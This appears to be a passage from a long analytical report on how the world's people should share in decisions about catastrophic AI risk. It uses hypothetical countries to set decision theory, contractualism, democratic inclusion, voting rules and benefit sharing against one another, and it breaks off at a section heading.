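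A coin toss shows why a society that follows unanimity and dominance has to ignore how utility is shared and consider only the total. Suppose the toss decides which of two people gets 10 units of utility and which gets nothing. Each has an expected utility of 5, so both prefer the toss to a certain 4.9, and by unanimity society should too. But a society that cared enough about equality would rank 4.9 each above 10 and 0, whichever way the coin landed. By dominance, it would have to prefer the certain 4.9 each, which contradicts the preference that unanimity requires.

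If Harsanyi is right and utility measures welfare, being more cautious about welfare gives a country no extra influence over the risk limit. Suppose AI doubles consumption in Arden, where a life is worth 6 units of utility, and raises it by 10% in Belmar, where a life is worth 3.7. Adding up the utilities gives a limit of 7.5%, although people in Belmar would accept only 2.5% for themselves, because Arden's larger gains outweigh the extra danger to Belmar.

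The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the utilities in the theorem may not measure welfare, because they only describe how a person chooses among gambles. Someone who is cautious about her own welfare can still follow expected utility theory if each further gain in welfare adds less to her utility. If society adds up utilities, her caution then affects how much it values improvements in her life, even those that involve no risk.

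Cibinel develops the objection with an example of two patients. One medicine will cure one of them completely and leave the other ill, and each has a 50% chance of being the one cured. A second medicine will half-cure both. If both patients like risk, they prefer the first medicine. Unanimity and dominance then imply that one full cure is a better outcome than two half-cures. If both patients are cautious, the same reasoning implies that it is a worse outcome. But the welfare in each outcome is the same in both cases. Cibinel concludes that if we respect people's shared preferences about risk, we can't judge outcomes by welfare alone.

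### Blessenohl's dilemma

In 2020 the philosopher Simon Blessenohl identified a further conflict that arises when people have different attitudes to risk. As *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022) describes it, we sometimes seem to have to choose either an option that everyone likes less than some alternative or one that is sure to turn out worse than some alternative.

For example, suppose Petra is cautious, with *r*(*q*) = *q*², and Luis is bold, with *r*(*q*) = √*q*. A fair coin determines their payoffs, measured in units of welfare.

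| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Petra 11, Luis 6 | Petra 1, Luis 6 |
| Option B | Petra 5, Luis 10 | Petra 5, Luis 0 |

Under option A, Petra gets 11 if a coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails, while Luis gets 6 either way. Under option B, Petra gets 5 either way, while Luis gets 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Petra values her gamble at only 3.5 (1 + 0.25 × 10), so she prefers the certain 5. Luis values his at about 7.1 (0.71 × 10), so he prefers it to the certain 6. Both therefore prefer option B, but it pays 10 and 5 instead of 11 and 6 on heads, and 5 and 0 instead of 6 and 1 on tails. Unless it matters which of them gets the larger amount, option B is certain to turn out worse.

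The same conflict can arise even if everyone has the same attitude to risk. Mogensen gives an example based on the Allais lottery, in which two cautious people both prefer one way of dividing the prizes to another. Whichever ticket wins, both divisions pay out the same amounts, but to different people. If the division they like less paid each of them an extra dollar, it would be certain to turn out better, but both people would still prefer the other.

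One response is to reject unanimity. Pettigrew points out that expected utility theory can also conflict with a unanimous preference when people disagree about the odds. He thinks people should have a say in which risk function we use for them, but not necessarily in the choice that follows from it. Mogensen replies that in the lottery case, total welfare is the same under both divisions whatever risk function we use, so we could give the two people no reason for ignoring what they both want.

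Mogensen instead thinks that respecting people's attitudes is incompatible with consequentialism, the view that only the value of outcomes matters morally. *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* proposes a solution based on the complaints each person could make about a decision. But Cibinel finds that theories which respect attitudes to risk either fail to give welfare its proper importance or give some people's welfare priority because of their attitude to risk, even when no risk is involved.

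Buchak's theory doesn't solve the problem either. In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism*, Nebel argues that Buchak's rule for society can override unanimous preferences and guarantee a worse distribution.

Arden and Belmar could face Blessenohl's dilemma if they negotiated over the profits from AI. Belmar is cautious and might want a fixed annual payment, while Arden is bold and might want to keep whatever was left. Both populations could prefer a treaty on these terms to one that was certain to leave the two countries better off overall. An international body that cared only about results would then have to block the treaty, even though everybody wanted it.

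### What the worst placed could reject

Under the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is permissible only if no one could reasonably reject the principle behind it, given the objections that other people would have to the alternatives. The theory doesn't add up gains and losses, so many small benefits can't outweigh one person's much more serious loss.

Contractualists disagree about whether to compare these objections before or after the outcome is known. Suppose a vaccine would spare a million people a month of illness but kill one of them, and nobody knows who. Before the outcome, each person would be accepting a one-in-a-million chance of death to avoid a month of illness, which most people would do. Afterwards, the person who died so that others could avoid that illness has by far the strongest objection. A rule that compared objections after the outcome would therefore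 forbid the vaccine, and probably most roads and medicines too.

*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends judging a choice by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. This allows the vaccine, but it has trouble with catastrophes. Each person's risk of death is the same under a 1-in-1,000 chance that everyone will die as under a lottery that is certain to kill one person in a thousand, so a rule based only on individual prospects treats the two as equally bad.

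*Assessing risky social situations* raises a related problem. Climate change might be certain to do serious harm without making anyone's prospects worse, because nobody knows who will lose and everyone has some chance of gaining. Judged only by individual prospects, climate change would then count as harmless.

Judging complaints after the event would seem to rule out accepting any chance of extinction from AI in return for higher incomes, because no increase in income matters as much to a person as staying alive. But Ines would also have a serious complaint if caution kept a cure from her, because she would lose 38 years of life, nearly as much as a neighbour with 40 years left would lose in a catastrophe. So Scanlon's view does not obviously require a rule against all risk if AI could save lives as well as end them.

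Judging a risk beforehand gives the most influence to the people with the least to gain. A neutral person in Belmar whose consumption would rise by 10% could reject any risk above 2.5%, and someone who would gain nothing could reject any risk at all. The fairness condition that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes for imposing risks is based on a similar concern.

Contractualists who judge a risk before its outcome is known also have to decide whether to use each person's own attitude to risk. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* reports that Scharding considers using individual attitudes unworkable and would use the population's average instead. For a shared risk, the relevant population would presumably be everyone exposed to it, so Arden could not rely on its own average.

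Even then, Belmar's attitude to risk would matter less than its share of the gains. If its people had *r*(*q*) = *q*² instead of being neutral, the highest risk they would accept for a 10% rise in consumption would fall from 2.5% to 1.3%. With the same *r*(*q*) = *q*², they would accept 8.2% if AI doubled their consumption.

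## Who is entitled to a say, and how votes turn into a limit

Officials in Arden could survey people in Belmar about their attitudes to risk and choose a limit that treats both countries fairly, without giving anyone in Belmar a vote. In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, Abizadeh (2008) contrasts two views of what makes political power legitimate. On the liberal view, a government must be able to justify its power to everyone it rules. The democratic view also requires those people to take part in the decision, so a wise dictator could meet the liberal standard but not the democratic one.

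If people must take part in a decision, someone has to decide which people. Philosophers have proposed including either everyone the decision affects or everyone the rules bind, while international law mostly deals with governments.

### Everyone the decision affects

Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code, that all must approve what touches all. Their modern example comes from a novel in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere with a giant gun. Some countries get milder weather and others get worse storms. Because foreigners have no vote in Texas, their governments send spies and, in one case, soldiers.

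By this principle, a farmer in Belmar has as much right to a say over Arden's AI as an engineer who works on it, because the AI could kill them both. Belmar's lack of an AI industry doesn't change this.

But the principle seems to give nearly everyone a say over nearly everything. Who is affected depends on which option wins, which in turn depends on who votes. The philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), avoids this circle by including everyone the decision could possibly affect, which in practice means giving people all over the world a vote through representatives. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought the principle was probably the best available, but he also repeated a half-serious comment by a friend in Latin America, who said his people should vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them. *Democracy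 and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's version is the only coherent one, but that it can't show where one electorate ends and another begins, which was the principle's original purpose.

This objection matters less for the risk of extinction. It would be absurd for eight billion people to vote on Arden's schools, but an AI system that could cause extinction endangers all of them.

Equal danger might not justify equal votes, though. Angell and Huseby (2020) argue in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* that the weight of a person's vote should depend only on how much the decision affects her interests. Over 40 years, each person in Arden stands to gain $400,000 from AI and each person in Belmar $20,000. At $10 million per life, a 1-in-1,000 risk of death adds $10,000 to each person's stake. The engineer therefore has $410,000 at stake and the farmer $30,000,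 so the engineer would get almost 14 votes for each of the farmer's. Measuring stakes in wellbeing would shrink the gap, because $500 a year means more to a poor farmer, but people would still get extra votes for profiting from a danger to others. It seems fairer to count only the danger, which gives each person one vote, though Ines could object that her life depends on the benefits.

People can also have a say without having a vote. Fung and Gray mention a right to speak at a council and a duty for decision-makers to review how their choices affect others. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2026) would leave developers responsible for assessing the risks of frontier models but give affected parties "supervisory rights". Depending on what those rights included, Belmar might be able to send inspectors to Arden but not to stop anything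 they found.

### Everyone the rules bind

Abizadeh relies on a narrower idea, the all-subjected principle, under which a state owes a democratic justification to everyone it coerces, whether by force or by threats of punishment. Coercion needs justifying because it puts one person under another's will, even if it leaves her with plenty of good options. Border guards use force against foreigners as well as citizens, so Abizadeh concludes that foreigners should have a part in deciding how a country controls its border. A country's own people can't justify excluding foreigners by voting to decide alone, because somebody had to settle who "the people" were before they could vote.

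This principle has an odd result for a country with no AI industry. Arden's licensing laws bind companies in Arden, not the farmer in Belmar. He might die in an accident those laws failed to prevent, but nobody is forcing him to do anything, so under this principle he has no claim to a vote on how much risk Arden takes.

Now suppose Arden and the other developer, Corvia, forbid everyone else to build frontier AI and enforce the ban with sanctions and raids on data centres. Because the ban coerces people in Belmar, the principle would give them a say in it, even though it makes them safer. They would still have no say in the AI development that endangers them.

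A defender could stretch the meaning of coercion to include exposure to a deadly risk, but has little need to, since Abizadeh doesn't reject the all-affected principle and says only that the argument about borders doesn't depend on it. The all-affected principle fits a shared risk better because people in Belmar object to being in danger, not to taking orders.

### The consent of states

In international law, governments usually speak for their people, and a treaty binds only the states that join it. Belmar and Arden have the same right to refuse a treaty on AI, but only Arden can use that right to control the risk. Arden's laboratories will carry on as before if Belmar refuses, and the treaty will not limit them if Arden refuses. Arden may have a duty to consult Belmar about serious dangers, but not to obey it.

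Countries that build AI have an obvious reason to prefer this arrangement. If Arden shared its decision equally with Belmar's 100 million people, each vote in Arden would count for half as much. Goodin observes in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that people who already have the vote tend to resist sharing it, because each new voter dilutes their power. Some radicals in Britain hoped that middle-class men, once they could vote, would help workers win the vote too. But after the Great Reform Act of 1832, many of those men defended the institutions they had once attacked.

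### The case for a veto

People who can't vote in Arden might claim a right to refuse the risk. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with their two closest relatives as a bridge ahead begins to lift. Jumping the gap would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and the driver asks whether to try it. Any sane passenger would refuse. Unlike the driver, the companies building AI have asked almost nobody whether they accept the risk.

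The argument for a veto runs as follows:

1. Nobody may impose a grave risk on other people without their consent.
2. Building frontier AI imposes a grave risk on everyone.
3. Most people have not consented.
4. Therefore, nobody may build it.

Whether AI imposes a grave risk depends on the system. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low, so the argument applies better to more capable systems. But Häggström had already put the risk in double-digit percentages in 2025. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for five of 24 kinds of AI risk, even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. However, their definition of catastrophe includes large financial losses, and risking a stock market crash does not require worldwide consent.

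It is much clearer that most people have not consented. Someone in Belmar who uses a chatbot from Arden has agreed to its terms of service but not to the dangers of the company's next system, and giving up the chatbot would not make her safer. Häggström thinks real consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed. Even if an American election met those conditions, only Americans could vote in it.

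The Manhattan Project is a precedent for taking a global risk without asking the people exposed to it. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, its physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and found this very unlikely, but they wrote in their report that further work was "highly desirable". The project went ahead anyway. We now know the atmosphere could not have ignited, but that does not show that the people in charge were entitled to take the risk.

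### Risks people impose every day

The claim that imposing a grave risk always requires consent is the hardest to defend. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that it would let you veto my driving in your town and let me veto your coal fire, until we all blocked one another in a "society of stalemates". These everyday risks are not tiny, since traffic kills more than a million people a year worldwide, or roughly one person in 7,000.

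Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. One solution is to ignore risks below some threshold, but it is hard to say where to set it. Robert Nozick noted that if stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, it is not obvious why a small chance of serious harm would not. Another solution is to allow the risk but require compensation. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* finds serious practical problems with both, and concludes that paralysis seems fatal to a right against risk unless someone can justify a threshold. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder is more optimistic that an ethics based on rights can solve the problem.

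Hansson presumes that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, then asks what could override that right. A benefit to somebody else is not enough. But requiring every risk to benefit the person exposed would be too strict, because I gain nothing from a stranger's car journey. Hansson therefore allows a risk if it belongs to a system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, you and I accept the risk from each other's driving, and we are both better off than if nobody drove.

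Arden and Belmar have no such exchange of risks, because Belmar has no frontier AI that endangers Arden. Belmar's people would want $5,000 a year to accept a 1-in-1,000 risk, but they get $500. If they would accept a tenth of the risk for a tenth of the money, the system would start to work to their advantage once Arden cut the risk to 1 in 10,000. Hansson's rule therefore gives them a right to refuse bad terms but not to block AI altogether.

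The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* noted that the public is also the most vulnerable group in aviation and medicine, while manufacturers and regulators are responsible for preventing harm. Compulsory standards, enforcement and legal liability partly make up for this imbalance. For AI, such protections are new or missing, and liability would not work after an extinction because nobody would be left to sue.

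### The cost of saying no

A veto favours whatever would happen without a decision, and that outcome can also be deadly. Ines will die in two years without a cure, and she has not consented to that either.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day. In the simplest version of Bostrom's model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, if it doesn't kill everyone. Launching it raises life expectancy if the chance of extinction is below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is about 40. When the model allows for safety improving over time, the best choice is often to wait, but usually for less than ten years.

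Like Jones, Bostrom concludes that poor people have more reason than rich people to accept the risk. The same goes for the old and the sick, who have less time to wait. This challenges the assumption that a veto would protect the world's poor. But Bostrom acknowledges that these groups may not want to accept the risk, since they might consider AI more dangerous than the model assumes or worry about their grandchildren.

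The number of deaths that AI might have prevented is a rough measure of the harm from delaying it. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of humanity. Even if AI could prevent all of these deaths, a one-year delay would save lives overall if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to reduce it by nearly eight. Someone who vetoes AI for ten years over a 0.1% risk of extinction therefore needs a justification other than the number of lives saved.

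One possible justification is that killing people is worse than failing to save them. A surgeon may not take a kidney from an unwilling stranger, even if Ines would die without it. This justification is weaker if Belmar has to use force to stop Arden's doctors from giving Ines a cure they already have.

The other main reply, in Häggström's *Full speed ahead!*, is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A surgeon needs consent even when an operation would clearly lengthen the patient's life, and may not operate on a whole ward just because the patients would live longer on average. A longer life expectancy is a reason to offer people the gamble, but it doesn't show that they have accepted it.

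Häggström asks for consent from a solid majority of the world's population rather than from everyone, because giving each person a veto would amount to a blanket prohibition. A 2025 statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* would ban superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it can be built safely and "strong public buy-in", but it doesn't specify which public.

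A vote would also have to offer the right choices. Hansson (2006) argues in *Informed Consent Out of Context* that informed consent, an idea from medicine, limits the public to accepting or rejecting a finished proposal. People in Belmar might reject Arden's system as it stands but support a safer version that took three years longer, and a yes-or-no vote wouldn't show that. Hansson also objects that engineers often can't tell exactly whose consent they need, but this problem doesn't arise with extinction, which would affect everyone.

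### Whether governments can consent for their people

If eight billion people can't each have a veto, their governments could hold vetoes on their behalf. But Belmar's rulers might accept the risk in return for a loan that they spend on palaces, or reject it to please an ally. Even an honest government has to act for young children, who can't consent, and choose between citizens who disagree. Differences between countries account for only a small part of the variation in attitudes to AI, so any national position will go against the views of many of the country's own people.

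Governments already commit their people to wars, debts and treaties, often with less public support than we would like. If Arden insisted on perfect representation only for AI, it would have a convenient excuse to ignore everyone. If Belmar's government doesn't speak for its people, Arden still has to find out what they want, perhaps with a survey or a referendum.

Arden should also be more suspicious of an unrepresentative government's approval than of its refusal. Under Buchak's Risk Principle, Arden already assumes that people it hasn't asked are cautious. A refusal is consistent with that assumption, and a dictator's approval is only weak evidence against it. This argument is weaker if people in Belmar are desperate for cures that AI could provide.

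### Six decision rules

Even if everyone agreed on who should have a say, they would still need a decision rule. The five imaginary countries below differ in size and in how much risk they would accept.

| Country | Highest risk of extinction it would accept | Population | Builds frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 300 million | Yes |
| B | 3% | 1,400 million | Yes |
| C | 0.5% | 450 million | No |
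| D | 4% | 1,400 million | No |
| E | 0.1% | 2,700 million | No |

Suppose that everyone within a country has the same tolerance and wants the limit to be as close to it as possible. The second assumption favours countries with a high tolerance, because someone who would accept a limit of up to 4% may prefer 1%.

Each figure covers all AI development rather than any one model. Häggström warns against applying a limit separately to each release. If each release carried a 2% risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

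| Rule | Limit | People who face more risk than they would accept | Risk of deadlock | Incentive to misstate tolerance | Does each person count equally? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A acts alone | 5% | 5,950 million (95%) | None | None | No |
| A and B must agree | 3% | 3,150 million (50%) | Fairly low | Some, while bargaining | No |
| Median state | 3% | 3,150 million (50%) | Low once adopted | None | No |
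| Mean, weighted by population | 1.9% | 3,150 million (50%) | Low once adopted | Very strong | Yes |
| Median person | 0.5% | 2,700 million (43%) | Low once adopted | None | Yes |
| Unanimity of states | 0.1% | None | High | Strong if countries can sell their consent | No |

When A acts alone, the most tolerant builder sets the level of risk for everyone. An agreement between A and B would lower the risk from 5% to 3%. Among the 6,250 million people in the five countries, that would prevent 125 million expected deaths, and only two governments would have to sign. But those governments would choose the limit to suit themselves, and half the world would still face more risk than it would accept.

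Using the median state's tolerance produces the same limit in this example, and it gives C as much influence as E, which has six times as many people. The result also depends on where the borders are. If E split into three countries with the same tolerance, the seven tolerances would be 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 3%, 4% and 5%, and the median would fall from 3% to 0.5% even though no one's tolerance had changed.

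### Why an average is easy to manipulate

Under a population-weighted mean, countries can gain by exaggerating. If the other countries answered honestly, D could raise the average to the 4% it wants by claiming a tolerance of 13.4%, and A could raise it to the 5% it wants by claiming about 70%.

If every country did this and could name any figure from 0% to 100%, A would say 100% and the other four would say zero. A has 4.8% of the people, so the limit would be 4.8%. No country could then get closer to what it wants by changing its answer, because A is already at the maximum and the others are at the minimum. A, the smallest country, would get almost the 5% it wants because there is much more room to exaggerate upwards from 5% than downwards from 0.1%.

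Capping the answers at 5% would change the result. A, B and D would all say 5%, C and E would say zero, and the limit would be about 2.5%. Whoever chose the cap would therefore strongly influence the limit.

Renault and Trannoy's *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (2003) shows that averaging votes leads to a single outcome when voters are strategic, and identifies conditions under which that outcome is closer to a minority's wishes than the result of majority rule would be. That could be an advantage when people are dividing a budget, but when countries vote on a limit for AI risk, the minority that gains is the country most willing to risk everyone's lives.

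### The median person and a solid majority

The median is much harder to manipulate. If D claimed a tolerance of 50% instead of 4%, its claim would still be above the median person's tolerance, and the limit would stay at 0.5%. D could change the result only by claiming less than 0.5%, which would move the limit further from what it wants.

But the median can be sensitive to small changes in population. C and E together have 50.4% of the people. If C had 390 million people instead of 450 million, they would have slightly less than half, and the limit would jump from 0.5% to 3%. The jump would probably be smaller in reality because people within each country disagree, so pollsters would need to take the median of individual answers rather than treat each country as a block.

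The median also leaves 2,700 million people in E facing five times the risk they would accept. Requiring a large enough majority would protect them. About 57% of people would accept a limit of 0.5%, so that limit would pass if Häggström's "solid majority" meant 55%. If it meant 60%, the limit would fall to 0.1%. Unanimity would produce the same limit, but it would also let a small country block the decision by itself.

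### What happens when countries can't agree

A unanimity rule protects the most cautious country only if nobody may build until everyone agrees. Under a treaty, A can refuse to join and keep building at 5%. Unanimity could therefore produce a limit of 0.1% or no limit, depending on what happens if the talks fail.

Unanimity also encourages countries to hold out for money. E could claim a tolerance of zero and offer to raise it for a payment. Some of the payment might be fair compensation for the danger and some extortion, but only E would know its real tolerance.

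Counting people equally would not solve the problem of getting A to join, because the median-person rule would require A to accept a limit ten times stricter than its own. A has more reason to negotiate with B, whose systems add to the danger A faces. E has nine times A's population but builds no frontier AI that it could offer to make safer in return.

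## Unequal access to the benefits

Country E has no frontier AI, so it can't offer to make its AI safer, but Country A could offer E a larger share of what AI produces. The people of Arden and Belmar had the same tolerance for danger and disagreed only because AI would raise incomes by $10,000 a year in Arden and $500 in Belmar. Dividing the gains more evenly might therefore bring their preferred limits closer together, and it might be a cheap way for Arden to get Belmar's agreement.

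### Who uses AI

Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product such as a chatbot in the second quarter of 2026. The share was 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported these estimates in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

In the previous quarter, the shares were 27.5% and 15.4%, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). The gap then grew from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points, although use rose by a slightly larger proportion in the South.

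Microsoft bases its estimates on anonymised data from its own software, which it adjusts for each country's internet access and mix of devices. Someone who asked a chatbot one question in three months counts the same as someone who used it all day. The adjustments are probably least reliable in the poorest countries, where fewer people have a computer that runs Microsoft's software.

The averages also hide large differences. Use reached 64.3% in Singapore but 13.4% in Thailand, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). The United States ranked 21st at 33.0%, so a country doesn't need its own frontier developers to use AI heavily. The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* puts use close to 5% in many low-income countries.

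UNDP also says that nearly 70% of AI users live in developing countries. Microsoft's averages give a similar figure, about 68%. Most users live in developing countries because most people do, but a person there is much less likely to use AI than someone in a richer country.

By contrast, Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) reports that more than 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria and Egypt used AI at work at least semi-regularly in 2025, compared with 58% worldwide. These figures appear to come from an online survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, so they probably describe office workers in Lagos fairly well but hardly apply to farmers.

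### Computing power, languages and clinics

In mid-2025, emerging and developing economies had less than a quarter of the world's data-centre capacity, according to the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026). Low-income countries, where roughly one in 12 of the world's people live, had less than 0.1% of capacity and accounted for less than 1% of ChatGPT use, compared with 40% of use for middle-income countries. Only one in four people in low-income countries used the internet in 2022.

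Belmar can rent computing power from abroad, but this leaves it dependent on the supplier. The United Nations panel warns that countries relying on foreign models and computers may gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards and safeguards.

Language also limits access. Developers build and test AI for only a small fraction of the more than 7,000 languages people speak. The panel cites an estimate that more than 1,000 languages now have the foundations needed for AI to serve their speakers properly. Models are also more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English, so some people get weaker protection as well as a worse product. Developers can narrow this gap. Microsoft attributes part of the recent growth in Asia to better performance in Asian languages.

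Even a good product in the right language may not help people if local services can't act on its results. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and saved thousands from preventable blindness because an existing network of clinics could treat them. A clinic in Belmar with the same software and no eye surgeon could detect the disease but not treat it.

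### How much incomes could rise

Economists generally expect AI to raise incomes more in rich countries than in poor ones. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimates that the effect on growth could be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Better access and preparation would narrow the difference, but probably not close it.

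People benefit unequally from AI partly because they do different kinds of work. The World Bank estimates that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI, compared with 26% in low-income countries. Workers in exposed jobs can become more productive or lose their jobs. In the Philippines, customer-support agents with an AI assistant became 15% more productive on average, but an employer could also use better AI to replace them.

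*Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, a study published by the Bank for International Settlements, likewise finds that industries relying on knowledge and skilled labour gain most.

The size of the gains is much less certain than their direction. For the United States, estimates reviewed by the World Bank range from 0.07 to about 1 percentage point of extra productivity growth a year. Over a decade, the lowest estimate would make the economy 0.7% larger, and the highest about 10% larger. Few studies cover poorer countries.

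The World Bank is more hopeful in *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), saying AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. This depends on governments quickly improving electricity, connectivity, skills and institutions. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), poorer countries need to adapt the AI tools they import, but they don't need to build enormous models of their own.

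Most of these estimates treat AI as a tool that people use at work. A system powerful enough to endanger everyone could have very different effects. In one of the United Nations panel's full-automation scenarios, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. People in Belmar who own no shares in Arden's companies could then become poorer despite the rise in output.

Such a system might also find cures, but these could reach poor countries late. In 1996, patients in rich countries began to receive drug combinations that control HIV, which cost more than $10,000 a year. Few Africans got them until after 2001, when an Indian manufacturer offered generic versions for about $350 a year, and millions died in the meantime. If Ines lived in Belmar, a cure discovered in Arden might not reach her within the two years she has left.

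### Whether the gains justify the risk

People in Belmar bear the same risk as people in Arden but receive only a twentieth of the gains. Economists and philosophers have proposed several tests of whether such an arrangement can be acceptable.

The simplest test is whether everyone gains even after accounting for the risk, which economists call a Pareto improvement. People in Belmar want at least $5,000 a year to accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe, but they get $500. Each is $4,500 short, so AI fails the test.

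AI passes a weaker test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Each person in Arden gains $5,000 more than they need to accept the risk. They could give $4,500 to someone in Belmar and keep $500, so AI passes even if Arden never pays anything.

*Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, describes two problems with adding up gains and losses: a large enough advantage for one person can justify any disadvantage to another, and exposing yourself to danger for profit counts the same as exposing someone else.

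The result also depends on how many people are in Belmar's position. Microsoft's averages imply that the Global South has about four working-age people for every one in the North. If there were four Belmars, the shortfall would be $18,000 for each person in Arden, who has only $5,000 to spare, so AI would fail even this weaker test.

A stronger test is whether the winners actually compensate the losers. With one Belmar, compensation would cost Arden $450 billion a year, or 45% of its gains, though no sum would be enough for someone like Tomas. Arden would have to pay in advance for the chance of harm, because after an extinction there would be nobody left to compensate.

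Sven Ove Hansson's condition is that a fair system of risk-taking must work to the advantage of each person exposed, so a gain in the national total is not enough. If Arden sends $450 billion and Belmar's rulers keep it, Arden has paid in full, but the farmer is no better off.

The system must also be equitable. If Arden paid $4,501 per person, each person in Belmar would come out $1 ahead and each person in Arden $499 ahead. If it paid $4,750, each person in either place would come out $250 ahead. The equal split seems fairer, but the system might still not be equitable if Arden makes all the rules.

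| Test | Arden pays nothing | Arden pays each person in Belmar $4,750 a year | Arden pays, but Belmar's rulers keep the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains from AI itself | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Winners could compensate losers | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Winners do compensate losers | Fails | Passes | Fails for most people |
| Hansson's condition | Fails | Passes if the system is also fair in other ways | Fails |

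### If country E had better access

In the five-country example, E is the largest and most cautious country. Suppose it is cautious because it expects little benefit from AI, and that better access would raise the risk it accepts from 0.1% to 2%.

| E's access to benefits | Highest risk E would accept | Limit set by the median person | Limit under unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
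| Wide | 2% | 2% | 0.5% |

The median person now lives in E, so the limit rises to 2%. C is now the most cautious country, so under unanimity the limit rises to the 0.5% that C accepts.

Such a large change in tolerance would require a great deal of access to AI's benefits. If E were as poor as Belmar, its tolerance in Jones's model would be 0.1% when AI raised consumption by about 0.4%, and 2% when AI raised it by about 8%. An 8% rise is close to the most optimistic of the ten-year estimates for the United States.

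Better access for E could also harm C. Under the median-person rule, C's 450 million people would face four times the risk they would accept while receiving nothing. If developers used the whole allowance, raising the limit from 0.5% to 2% would add about 94 million expected deaths across the five countries. An agreement between A and E about sharing benefits therefore needs to account for everyone else who shares the risk.

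If A can act alone, the limit stays at 5% whatever E thinks, and A doesn't need to offer E anything for its agreement. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* predicts that many countries not at the frontier of AI development will demand a share of the benefits as a condition of joining an international agreement. Their threat to stay out is effective only if A needs them to join.

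### Ways of sharing the gains

GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. *Ways Forward for Global AI Benefit Sharing* divides proposals by whether they would share money, access to advanced AI, or the resources needed to develop it.

AI companies have made broad promises to share AI's benefits. GovAI notes that "broadly distributed benefits" is the first principle in OpenAI's charter. Under a windfall commitment, a company would turn such a promise into a formula by agreeing in advance to give away part of its profits if they become enormous.

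Suppose a company promised to give away 20% of any annual profit above 1% of world output. World output is about $120 trillion, so the company would owe nothing until its annual profit passed $1.2 trillion, far more than any company earns today. On a profit of $2 trillion, it would owe $160 billion. That is about $25 for each person in the Global South, or $230 each if it all went to low-income countries. An extra $230 could greatly improve the life of someone living on less than $3 a day, but both amounts are far below the $4,500 that Belmar's people want.

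The promise also costs the company nothing while the company is small, so it is easy to sign and perhaps easy to abandon. The danger may also come before the profits. If a system caused a catastrophe during testing, people in Belmar would have carried the risk without receiving any money.

Sharing access could help sooner. Arden's companies could offer Belmar's schools and hospitals cheap use of their models while keeping the models on their own servers. But the companies could withdraw the service at any time, including when Belmar criticised their safety record. Publishing a model's weights would leave Belmar most independent, because nobody could revoke its access. It may also add most to the shared risk, because anyone could remove the safeguards.

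Shared computing involves a similar choice. Researchers in Belmar could use a public data centre to adapt existing models to local languages and crops with little danger. If they used it to train frontier models, they would become one more builder whose mistakes could harm everyone. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) considers an international body that would help countries gain access to frontier AI, which might reduce their incentive to build it separately.

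Capacity building means training people and improving the institutions that make AI useful. The World Bank favours "small AI", inexpensive systems that can work on a phone with a poor connection and help a farmer identify a crop disease. Such systems add little to catastrophic risk, and a foreign company can't take back a nurse's training. But many of the gains from training and small AI don't require dangerous frontier systems, which weakens the claim that Belmar must accept those systems to benefit from AI.

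### The nuclear bargain

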